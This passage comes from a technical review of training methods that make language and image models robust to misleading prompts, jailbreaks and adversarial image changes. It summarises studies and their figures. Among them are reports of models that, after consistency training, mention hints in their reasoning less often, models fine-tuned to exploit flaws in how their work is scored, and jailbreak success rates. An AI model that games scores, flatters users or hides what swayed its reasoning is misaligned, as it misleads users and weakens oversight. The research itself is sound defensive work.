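Developers can also leave the model as it is and train a second one to check its output. Such a detector can abstain or object without making the first model more cautious, but it faces the same problem of transferring from one kind of hallucination to another. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HaluCheck, a benchmark for detectors with about 43,000 pairs of correct and altered examples in Chinese and English. Some of the altered examples are factual texts in which language models attached a fact to the wrong person or place, changed a number or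 invented a detail. The others are records of AI agents at work, changed so that the agent plans from an unsupported assumption, misuses a tool or misreads what the tool returned.

Even without special training, a model that was good at one task wasn't necessarily good at the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of 14 models at detecting altered facts about real things, with an accuracy of about 84%. On the agent records, no model scored above 64.6% in Chinese or 72.4% in English. Supervised fine-tuning helped models recognise particular patterns of hallucination, but Qiu and colleagues found that the improvement did not reliably carry over to data unlike the training set.

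This is unsurprising because the tasks differ. A detector can often catch a wrong date from general knowledge, or from traces left by the language model that edited the sentence. Neither helps when a search found two flights and an agent reports three. The detector then has to compare the claim with the search result in the record.

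## Training a model to answer the same with and without the misleading part

If the misleading part of a prompt is easy to remove, such as a user's wrong guess, a developer can use consistency training instead of adding a detector. The model often answers well without the guess, so that answer can serve as the training target for the prompt that includes it.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the version that most later work builds on.

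1. Give the model a clean prompt, with nothing misleading in it, and record its answer along with any reasoning.
2. Add a misleading element to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer to the altered prompt.

Nobody has to know which answer is right, so developers can use the method on questions they can't mark themselves. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general loss that covers this recipe and its relatives:

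**minimise over θ: the average over x, τ₁ and τ₂ of d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )**

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting the same prompt x, f is whatever should stay the same between them, and d measures how far apart the two results are. In most of the methods below, one presentation is the clean prompt, and the original model's response to it stays fixed as the target. Otherwise the model could also reach agreement by getting worse on clean prompts. (TRADES, the image-training method that penalises changes in a network's output, rests on a similar idea.)

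When f is the output text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the recorded answer after reading the altered prompt. Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time after the user suggests Sydney. If the recorded answer is "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and training reduces it by raising the 40%. About one recording in ten contains a wrong answer, which training reinforces in the same way. Over many recordings, the average loss is lowest when the model answers "Canberra" 90% of the time on the altered prompt, so the method trains the model to match its own behaviour on the clean prompt rather than to be correct.

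The other main choice for f is the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads each token. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) proposed this version, with a loss equal to the squared distance between the activations on the altered prompt and those on the clean one, averaged over layers and tokens. This loss can only compare tokens that both prompts share, and training was stable only when the researchers restricted it to the matching text at the end of the two prompts. The method therefore has almost nothing to compare when the misleading element comes last.

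### From one kind of suggestion to eight other biases

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 altered prompts, half of them with step-by-step reasoning, and 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general skills. The misleading element was always a user suggesting an answer. GPT-4 wrote 64 phrasings of the suggestion, which appeared at different places in the prompt. The suggested answer was random, and so sometimes correct, because the model was supposed to ignore suggestions rather than do the opposite. They also trained a control model on the same amount of its own text, but with no suggestions in the prompts.

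The test used new question sets and nine kinds of bias, eight of which were absent from training. For most kinds, the biased reasoning rate measures how much more often a model picks a particular wrong answer when the prompt is biased toward that answer than when it is unbiased. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it measures how often the model changes its answer.

| Misleading element | Before training | Control | Consistency training | Share remaining |
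|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% | 0.14 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% | 0.34 |
| Chat already shows the model giving a wrong answer | 33% | 32% | 25% | 0.74 |
| Same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% | 0.89 |
| Black square that marked right answers in the examples | 52% | 34% | 21% | 0.41 |
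| Examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost | 34% | 33% | 25% | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Order of two answers under comparison | 51% | 48% | 49% | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight held-out biases | 43% | 38% | 27% | 0.63 |

Training removed 86% of the bias it targeted and 37% of the average held-out bias. The control, which only trained the model further on its own answers, removed 12% of the held-out bias, so that further training accounts for about five of the sixteen points gained. The rest is real transfer, some of it to biases that have little in common with the user's opinion targeted in training, such as a black square beside an option.

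The two weakest cases have different explanations. An argument for a wrong answer can lead a model to copy its faulty reasoning, whereas most of the other biases probably work by drawing the model's attention to one option. Training still helped in this case, since the control got worse. Answer order is harder to fix because the prompt contains no misleading text to ignore. Developers also can't use this method to train against it directly, because two answers always come in some order and there is no clean prompt to record answers from.

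Beyond those two cases, Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern. Similarity to the training attack is a poor guide to how much of a bias's effect remains. Of the two biases they considered perhaps most like a user's suggestion, a wrong answer already in the chat retained 0.74 of its effect and a wrong answer in an earlier example retained 0.29.

Varying the phrasing of the one training attack mattered a great deal. When a single phrasing replaced the paraphrases, the share remaining on held-out biases was 0.80, not far below the control's 0.88. A fixed phrase gives the model an easy shortcut, much as a false sentence in a fixed place did for reading models. The number of examples containing a suggestion mattered less. The share remaining still fell to 0.66 when only 2,000 of the 100,000 training examples contained one.

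The training did not make the model less sensitive to wording in general. Chua and colleagues reworded each of several hundred questions ten times and measured how much the model's answers varied. The variation rose slightly, from 1.01 to 1.10 bits, for both the trained model and the control. Less variation is possible, since GPT-4 scored 0.76 bits. Accuracy on clean prompts fell only from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as for the control. On tasks that require repeating a user's mistake exactly, accuracy fell further, from 52.4% to 45.0%, an early sign that the model might be learning to ignore too much.

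### Matching text, activations or the model's latest answers

Before training on activations, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching them to those from a clean prompt could work. They copied the activations from a clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it processed the version with a user's wrong suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Activation training is meant to make the model produce those activations on its own.

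Across four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on text and training on activations reduced sycophancy about equally. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded on average 5.7% of the time after text training and 38.1% after activation training. The text-trained model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, 75.5% compared with 88.3%. Some of the extra refusals came from how Irpan and colleagues selected the final model, and milder settings caused fewer of them. On ClearHarm, a collection of harmful requests, text training cut the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. These tests mixed familiar and new attacks, so the drop doesn't measure transfer alone.

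The model does not seem to learn the same thing from the two losses. In Gemma 3 4B, text training made the model's answers more consistent but moved the activations for the clean and altered prompts further apart, so a model can evidently give the same answer without processing the two prompts alike. Activation training hardly lowered the text loss.

Both methods use targets that stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead have the model write a new answer to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores each token of that answer. The score is:

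**log (probability of the token for the current model, altered prompt) − log (its probability for the frozen copy, clean prompt)**

If the current model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy gives it 0.05, the log probabilities differ by ln 10, or about 2.3, and training makes "Sydney" less likely. This corrects the mistakes the model is making now, rather than answers recorded before training began.

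Across three models, this lowered the average rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while fine-tuning on recorded answers lowered it to 11.2%. The test questions were new but the kind of suggestion was not. The jailbreak test comes closer to measuring transfer, because Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each finished defence. It succeeded on about 97% of held-out harmful requests against undefended models. Against two Qwen3 models trained on recorded answers it succeeded on about 12% and 4%, and against the on-policy versions on 0% and 1%. (The paper's abstract puts the recorded-answer defence at 87% on average, but the detailed results imply about 95%.)

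On a third model, gpt-oss-20b, both defences stopped nearly every attack. Jailbreak training on recorded answers reduced the model's accuracy to single digits on three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while the on-policy version preserved a substantial part of its ability. The on-policy version needs more computing power because the model has to write new answers throughout training.

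### New cues and new places

The 37% average for GPT-3.5 has not held for every model. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models on prompts that contain an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on difficult exam questions with five held-out biases. Text training lowered the held-out average for Llama 3.1 8B but not for GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because it made GPT-OSS-20B significantly more likely to keep a wrong answer already in the chat.

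Text training also made the models less honest about hints. Imran and colleagues found that when a hint still swayed the trained models, they acknowledged it less often than before. The recorded answer comes from a prompt with no hint, so it never mentions one, and any mention of the hint raises the loss. Acknowledgment also fell for held-out biases, even in GPT-OSS-20B, whose resistance to those biases had not improved on average. A developer who reads a model's reasoning to catch such errors would find them harder to see.

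Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the hint. Suppose those rates are 40% and 5%. Each reply then gets a reward of −(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40), where T is 1 if the reply follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. A reply that follows the hint gets −0.21 and one that resists it gets 0.14, regardless of its reasoning. Rate matching lowered the held-out average for both models and mostly preserved their tendency to mention the hint. It used only 64 training questions, but sampled 128 replies to each version of every question.

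Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods: matching text, activations, rates, and attention (how much the model draws on each earlier token). They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, always with the user's suggestion before the question. All four methods reduced the effect of that suggestion, but they were less effective against five other kinds of cue. For Llama, text training left the average effect of those five almost unchanged.

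Rate matching transferred best, though part of its measured lead on Gemma came from a bias towards answering "D". The trained model gave that answer to 54% of clean questions, and a model that always answers "D" will appear to resist every hint towards another letter. After a rough correction for this bias, rate matching's advantage over text training on held-out cues nearly disappeared. On Llama, it kept a clear lead.

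Moving the familiar suggestion within the prompt often weakened the defence. When the suggestion was at the front, every method removed at least 80% of its harmful effect on the test questions. When it came after the answer options, matching activations or attention removed only 14–28%. When it came at the very end, text training made Llama more susceptible than before training. Varying the position during training restored protection at the end for both models, but halved Llama's protection at the front. Chua and colleagues had varied the position from the start, which may be one reason their model transferred better.

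Gupta and colleagues also investigated the errors that remained after training. In both models, a small set of attention heads, which carry information between tokens, passes the cue on to the answer. Resetting those heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of these errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had apparently weakened the cue's influence without removing the mechanism that passes it on. Both models were small and answered with a single letter, so the results could differ for larger models that reason first.

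This training can protect a model much better against new misleading content than against misleading content in a new position in the prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts in which biographical facts lead a model to adopt the identity of a historical or fictional figure. Text training on facts about Hitler stopped a 27-billion-weight Gemma model from adopting any of the 44 identities in the test, 43 of them new. Training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well. But when the facts came after the question instead of before it, none of the consistency methods gave adequate protection.

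### Training for one problem and worsening another

The same paper includes a table showing how training transfers between quite different problems, all measured on Gemma 3 27B. Sycophancy is the share of biased reasoning remaining, and the jailbreak column gives the attack success rate. Frustration is how much replies read like distress, on a scale from 0 to 10, after a user repeatedly rejects the model's answers. The last column gives the increase in compliance with harmful requests when an attack interferes with the start of a reply. Lower is better in every column, and bold marks the problem used in training.

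| Trained against | What training matched | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Interference with the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | Activations | **0.04** | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | Text | 0.42 | **0.51** | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | Text | 0.94 | 0.87 | **0.54** | 0.40 |

Training the model to stay calm under rejection worked as intended, but it also raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 0.49 to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay composed and keep helping under pressure, which suits a frustrating puzzle but not a dangerous request. More generally, they propose that training on one problem helps with another when both need the same correction, and makes the other worse when they need opposite corrections.

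The jailbreak row doesn't fit that account neatly. Training on jailbreaks didn't improve the jailbreak result, which was slightly worse at 0.51 than the untrained 0.49, yet it cut sycophancy to 0.42 and frustration to 0.81. If the model had learned a general resistance to misleading pressure, we would expect to see it first on the jailbreak test. Some of the benefit could come from fine-tuning on the model's own answers, as it did in Chua and colleagues' control, but the table has no such control.

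A shared correction should also work in both directions. Jailbreak training reduced frustration almost as much as direct training did, but frustration training made jailbreaks far more successful. The other harmful result, the rise in frustration to 5.91 after sycophancy training, may be due more to the method than to the problem, because all three activation-level methods made frustration worse even when Gautam and colleagues used them to train on frustration directly. The figures in the last column are not all clear gains either, because they subtract the model's compliance without the attack. They can fall because a model has become more willing to comply without the attack, which is a real possibility for the model trained to stay calm.

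In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tested the idea of opposite corrections more directly. They had two models debate trivia questions and collected pairs of better and worse replies, in which the better reply either kept a correct answer or gave up a wrong one. They then used preference training to produce three versions of each model: one trained only to resist persuasion, one only to accept it, and one on an equal mixture of both. Finally, they tested the models by challenging correct answers with false claims and wrong answers with true corrections.

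| Training | Mistral 7B: keeps a right answer | Mistral 7B: accepts a true correction | Llama 8B: keeps | Llama 8B: accepts | Llama 70B: keeps | Llama 70B: accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

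The predicted conflict is clear in the two smaller models. Resist-only training more than doubled the share of right answers they kept but cut the share of true corrections they accepted by about two-thirds. For the 70B model, acceptance fell from 61.5% to 13.7% with no gain in resistance. Some of its training runs produced a model that refused to answer any questions, so part of that drop came from a general failure rather than a conflict between the two skills.

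A test of resistance alone could have hidden the accuracy lost with resist-only training. On a separate set of questions, an adversary got the untrained 70B model to adopt false claims 60.8% of the time, compared with 15.1% after resist-only training and 22.7% after balanced training. Those rates make resist-only training look like the better defence. The resist-only model's accuracy also barely changed when a user asked "Are you sure?", moving from 43.9% to 43.5%. But the untrained model's accuracy was 73.1% before the same challenge. The balanced model's accuracy was 73.2% before it and 73.4% after.

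The persuasion results support Gautam and colleagues' explanation, with the amendment that opposite corrections conflict when training includes only one of them. Balanced training taught the Llama models both to resist and to accept, apparently by giving them practice at comparing their own answer with the proposed one. In an analysis of the 8B version, the probabilities the model assigned to these two answers predicted about 96% of its decisions to switch. Training for calm might therefore do less harm if the data also included harmful requests to refuse, although Gautam and colleagues' table does not include such a mixture.

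### When the recorded answer is wrong

One objection to consistency training is that it preserves the model's original answer, even if that answer is wrong. If a model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital on the clean prompt, the method trains it to give the same answer when a user correctly suggests Canberra.

In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, text training often rewarded the model for rejecting a correct suggestion. The suggestion was correct in 239 of the training questions, and Gemma's recorded answer disagreed with it in 144 of them. On questions that the models got wrong without help, the original versions followed the suggestion more than half the time, whether it was correct or incorrect. After training with any of the four methods, they followed both kinds far less, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for incorrect ones. Tests that use only incorrect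 suggestions can't detect the drop for correct ones.

The objection is weaker as a claim about overall accuracy. A model that always gave the same answer with a hint as without one would be no less accurate when given a hint. It would also be unable to learn from a user who knows better, but a developer worried about manipulation may accept that loss.

Changing the targets hasn't solved the problem so far. Gupta and colleagues tried two alternatives. In one, they used the known correct answers to set the targets, keeping recorded answers that were right and replacing wrong ones when the suggestion was right. In the other, the targets treated the suggestion as evidence with a certain chance of being true. Both versions preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions but removed less of the influence of wrong ones. When the suggestion is a single letter without reasons, a model has little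 except its own knowledge to judge it by, so a better result might require hints that come with arguments, as in the persuasion experiment.

The problem is more serious when the model behaves badly even without the misleading part. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied consistency training. In models that already tended to confirm users' wrong arithmetic, activation training raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, and text training raised it by 10.0. The increase was reliable with activation training, appearing in 18 of 20 runs, but not with text training, where sycophancy fell in 7 of 20.

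Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues found the opposite because they started from ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic. The objection predicts the same thing. In Africa and Mani's own example, however, the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and offers no opinion to agree with, so it isn't obvious how the recorded answer would be sycophantic. The models may have picked up a habit of praising and confirming even when there is nothing to confirm.

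In models trained to exploit flaws in how their work is scored, however, the same two consistency training methods reduced that behaviour by 55.2 and 48.5 points. Africa and Mani think this is because cheating on a score is a less stable behaviour than agreeing with the user. Cheating takes many forms and breaks down when the prompt changes, whereas agreement follows much the same template everywhere. Prior training also affected the results. Averaged over their consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning but barely changed (−0.2) in the tuned versions.

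Developers can reduce the risk by filtering the recorded answers. For their jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when a jailbreak was added, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. A refusal is easy to recognise, so this filter needed little human judgement. Filtering answers to hard factual questions would require someone to know which ones are right, and the method was attractive mainly because it didn't need that knowledge.

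## Training image models on several attacks at once or on a broader set

The language models in the persuasion experiment did best when trained on both false claims and true corrections. For image models, the equivalent is training on every attack the developer can list. A more ambitious approach is training that should also protect against unlisted attacks.

### Averaging the attacks or taking the worst

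Suppose a developer lists n attacks. For each training image, a search finds the most damaging change that each attack allows, which gives n losses, m₁ to mₙ. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training on them:

**"Average": minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of (m₁ + … + mₙ) / n**

**"Max": minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of the largest of m₁, …, mₙ**

Here is a small example with invented losses for two images.

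| Image | Faint noise | Few-pixel change | Rotation | Loss under "average" | Loss under "max" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Lorry | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Both images | | | | 0.4 | 0.95 |

"Max" trains on only the rotated cat and the noisy lorry, while "average" trains on all six altered images. Suppose an update would bring all three of the cat's losses to 0.5. This would be an improvement under "max", where the cat's loss would fall from 1.0 to 0.5, but not under "average", where it would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. With only two classes, a loss below about 0.69 means a correct answer, so after the update the network would classify the cat correctly under all three attacks instead of two. "Max" is therefore the better match for union accuracy. Both objectives require a separate search for every attack, so the computation needed for training grows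 in proportion to the number of attacks.

The next table gives the union accuracy that Tramèr and Boneh measured. The last column gives a ceiling, the lowest accuracy among separate networks each trained and tested on one of the attacks.

| Images and attacks | Best network trained on one attack | "Average" | "Max" | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
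| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation with shifts | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| Handwritten digits, ℓ∞ and rotation with shifts | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| Handwritten digits, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 6.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 71.8% |

Including each attack in training helps a great deal, especially when the attacks are as different as noise and rotation, but error is usually 5 to 10 points higher than for networks that each face a single attack. This loss is far smaller than in the toy problem with mutually exclusive attacks, where no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with either objective reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they had enough capacity to fit both attacks but did not generalise well to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they failed to find features that resist both attacks.

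### When training hides the gradient

The digits in the last row are an exception, with a shortfall of about 19 points. This is partly due to gradient masking, which had already made the ℓ∞-trained digit network look resistant to ℓ2 changes. That network's filters don't respond to a pixel until its brightness passes 0.3, so a search that follows gradients misses the attacks beyond that threshold.

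Adding ℓ2 attacks to the training doesn't remove this weakness, because the training uses the same kind of search. A network can lower its training loss either by resisting damaging changes or by making them hard to find. Measured by the ℓ2 gradient search used in training, the ℓ∞-trained network looked better than a network trained on the changes that search finds, scoring 78.1% against 74.7%. Under the strongest of several attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network scored only 11.3%, while the ℓ2-trained one scored 71.8%.

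A network trained only on ℓ2 changes happens not to learn the threshold filters. When ℓ∞ changes are added to the training mixture, the filters help resist them but also mask the gradients for ℓ1 and ℓ2. The "max" network scored 75.7% under the ℓ2 gradient search but 56.0% when Tramèr and Boneh kept the best of several attacks on each digit. They suggest training on attacks that do not use gradients, or extending defences with mathematical guarantees to several attacks, but both require a lot of computation.

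### Mixing noise with rotation

Union accuracy measures how well a model holds up when the attacker picks one attack for each image. An attacker could instead combine half of the allowed noise with half of the allowed rotation. Tramèr and Boneh tested such mixtures on their "max" networks, letting the attacker choose the proportions.

| Images and attacks | One attack per image | Mixtures allowed |
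|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ℓ∞ and rotation with shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation with shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing two kinds of noise helps an attacker little, and against a linear classifier it doesn't help at all. Suppose the correct answer leads by 10 points, and the full amount of either noise lowers that lead by 8. In a linear classifier, half the noise has half the effect, so half of each lowers the lead by 4 + 4 = 8, and the classifier still answers correctly. Deep networks behave almost linearly close to an image, which would explain the small drop in the last row.

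Rotation does not scale in this way, because in the toy problem even a small rotation may move the strong feature away from where the classifier looks for it. If half of the allowed rotation lowers the lead by 7, adding half of the noise brings the total reduction to 11, and the network gets the image wrong. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixtures are strictly stronger in the toy problem for linear classifiers that give the strong feature the most weight and every other feature some positive weight. So a developer who has trained a network on both noise and rotation still can't assume that it resists the two together.

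### Longer lists of attacks

Running a separate search for each of 21 attacks on every image is very slow. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) train on one attack at each step and let an algorithm choose which. They treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") while paying to play each one. The 21 attacks are three ℓp attacks, a perceptual attack and seventeen visible distortions such as fog, wood grain and kaleidoscope patterns.

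Each attack has a reward R with two parts. One part measures how fast the network's loss on that attack has been falling over its recent uses. The other measures what happened to the remaining attacks. If the loss on fog has changed since fog last appeared, the algorithm divides the credit or blame among the attacks used in between, according to how often it used each. The score of an attack is then:

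**e^(10R) + √(2 ln N / Nₐ)**

N is the number of steps so far, and Nₐ is the number of those steps that used this attack. An attack with a higher score is more likely to come next. The second term raises the scores of rarely used attacks so that they still get chosen. After 1,000 steps, it adds about 1.2 for an attack used 10 times and about 0.4 for one used 100 times.

The comparison started from networks already adversarially trained against one ℓp attack. The accuracies in the table are averages over the 21 attacks, with more weight on those the researchers considered most important.

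| Method | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Average" over all attacks | 51.5% | 56.3% | 47,241 seconds |
| One random attack per step | 51.4% | 55.9% | 2,387 seconds |
| One attack per step, chosen by the bandit | 51.8% | 57.8% | 2,408 seconds |

The bandit matches or beats the "average" objective in about a twentieth of the time. But choosing attacks at random is just as fast, so nearly all of the saving comes from using one attack per step. Compared with random choice, the bandit adds about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, which is within the usual variation between runs, and nearly 2 points on the house numbers. All 21 attacks were used in training, so the results don't measure protection against new ones.

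Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained network on one attack after another to measure how training on each affected resistance to the others. Training on ℓp attacks improved resistance to most of the visible distortions, while training on most of the distortions reduced resistance to ℓp attacks. The network began with ℓ∞ resistance, so it had more of that resistance to lose, and starting with a different network might give a more even result.

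Some pairs of attacks remain hard to defend against together. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) tested defences against ℓ∞ noise and colour shifts on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. An existing method called RAMP scored 25.5% under noise, as much as training on noise alone, but only 2.9% under colour shifts. Another method, MNG, scored 4.7% under noise and 30.3% under colour shifts. Xie and colleagues attribute the conflict to how steeply a network's loss changes with its input. A network that ignores colour has to respond more strongly to the remaining evidence to reach the same confidence, so noise does more damage.

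Their own method uses different parts of the network for the two kinds of attack. Noise mostly affects an image's fine detail and a colour shift affects broad areas, so a small classifier uses such patterns to predict the kind of attack and sends the image to the matching part. The method scored 13.6% under noise and 37.4% under colour shifts. These scores are much better balanced, but the noise score is still only about half of what training on noise alone achieves. The classifier also relies on patterns from known attacks, so it might send an image with a new kind of change to the wrong part.

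### Limiting how different an image looks

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi limit how different an altered image can look from the original, rather than its ℓ∞ distance. They wanted a single perturbation set that would contain most of the attacks on such lists. A slight change of colour can look harmless and still have a very large ℓ∞ size, so an ℓ∞ limit large enough to include it would also allow severe noise.

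To estimate that difference, they use LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. It feeds both pictures through an image network, rescales the activations in each layer, and takes the straight-line distance between the two sets. In a study of about 14,000 judgements, people saw two pictures for a second each and said whether they were the same. People noticed attacks with larger LPIPS distances more often, with a correlation of 0.94.

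Perceptual adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training but limits image changes by LPIPS distance instead of ℓp distance. The attack search raises the loss, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. Either a separate network, such as AlexNet, or the network being trained can measure the distance. The table shows results on CIFAR-10. Union accuracy covers the four attacks listed before it, and the last column shows accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack, which the researchers developed.

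| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warp | Recolouring | Union | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| All four attacks, "max" | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
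| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training did as well as or better than training on all four attacks, though it used none of them and took a quarter of the time. The version with the best union accuracy lost more than 12 points on clean images, but the version that used its own network kept most of its clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, perceptual training reached 32.5% union accuracy over five attacks, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training. Its clean accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 75.3% for ℓ2 training and 89.1% for ordinary training.

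It is debatable how unforeseen these attacks are. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the perceptual attack also succeeded on nearly all the ImageNet-100 pictures on which an ℓ2 attack or a warp succeeded, and Dai and colleagues point out that the set of changes allowed by the perceptual attack contains much of what the other attacks allow. The method seems to work mainly because it covers more changes, so it is less likely to protect against changes outside its limit. For example, a patch on a road sign is plainly visible and may lie outside that limit. Protection inside the limit is also weak, since the strongest perceptual attack cut accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

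The learned measure may not even be the main reason for the gains. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, kept the penalty but replaced LPIPS with plain ℓ2 size. Their search maximises:

**L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ × (the ℓ2 size of δ)**

The weight λ follows the same schedule for every image, and there is no fixed limit on δ. The search therefore makes large changes to images the network classifies confidently and hardly changes those it already gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy matched at about 80%, this method averaged 55.4% accuracy over seven held-out attacks and distortions, compared with 49.4% for perceptual training, although perceptual training did better on warps (45.3% against 41.6%). On ImageNet-100 the figures were 40.5% for this method and 37.4% for perceptual training.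 Azizmalayeri and Rohban also found that LPIPS steers the changes towards the background, probably because the network it uses responds mostly to the main object.

The same comparison includes a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. It averaged 46.9% on the seven held-out tests, slightly less than the 47.7% of a network trained on ℓ2 changes alone. Training on more attacks of a similar kind evidently does little to protect a network against different kinds.

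### Keeping the features still

Dai and colleagues start from a set S that the developer trains on and ask what would limit the damage from a larger set T. Their answer depends on a network's features, the numbers it computes from an image before giving an answer. They define variation as the greatest distance between the features of any two altered versions of the same image, averaged over images:

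**V(h, S) = the average over x of [ the maximum over x′ and x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖ ]**

Here h computes the features, S(x) contains the versions of x that S allows, and the bars mean straight-line distance. Variation regularisation adds this quantity to the usual loss:

**minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ worst loss in S(x) + λ × greatest feature distance in S(x) ]**

Each training step runs two searches, one for the most damaging version of the image and one for the pair of versions whose features differ most.

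The justification is a bound on how much worse a network can do on T than on S, provided that T contains S:

**worst-case loss on T − worst-case loss on S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)**

σ limits how fast the final answer can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the answer. The original image belongs to both sets, so the worst loss on S is at least the loss on the original. The worst loss on T can exceed the loss on the original by at most ρσ times the greatest feature distance between the original and any image in T. Averaging over images gives the bound.

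A developer who trained on noise and is worried about rotation can still meet the containment assumption by defining T as "noise or rotation", which contains S.

Nobody can compute V(h, T) for an unknown attack, so Dai and colleagues assume an expansion function s that turns variation on the training set S into a limit on variation on the larger set T: V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)). This inequality has to hold for every network the training might produce, and s has to shrink to zero as its input does. If s multiplies by 4, a training variation of 0.2 limits the variation on T to 0.8, and halving the training variation halves the limit.

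Such a function exists for ℓp attacks on linear features that do not stretch some directions vastly more than others. It can't exist if the possible networks include an ideal version of the digit network, whose features stay fixed under changes up to 0.3 and jump beyond that, so that its variation is zero on S and positive on T. Dai and colleagues measured variation on 315 saved real networks for each of two training attacks, and a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the results. They tested only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, and they warn that the bound can be loose and a poor predictor of the actual loss.

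The method works better than you might expect from that warning. The table shows accuracy without and with the extra term. In the warp column, the attacker can use either a warp or the training attack. The union adds recolouring and larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes. ImageNette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Images and training attack | No attack | Training attack | Warp | Union |
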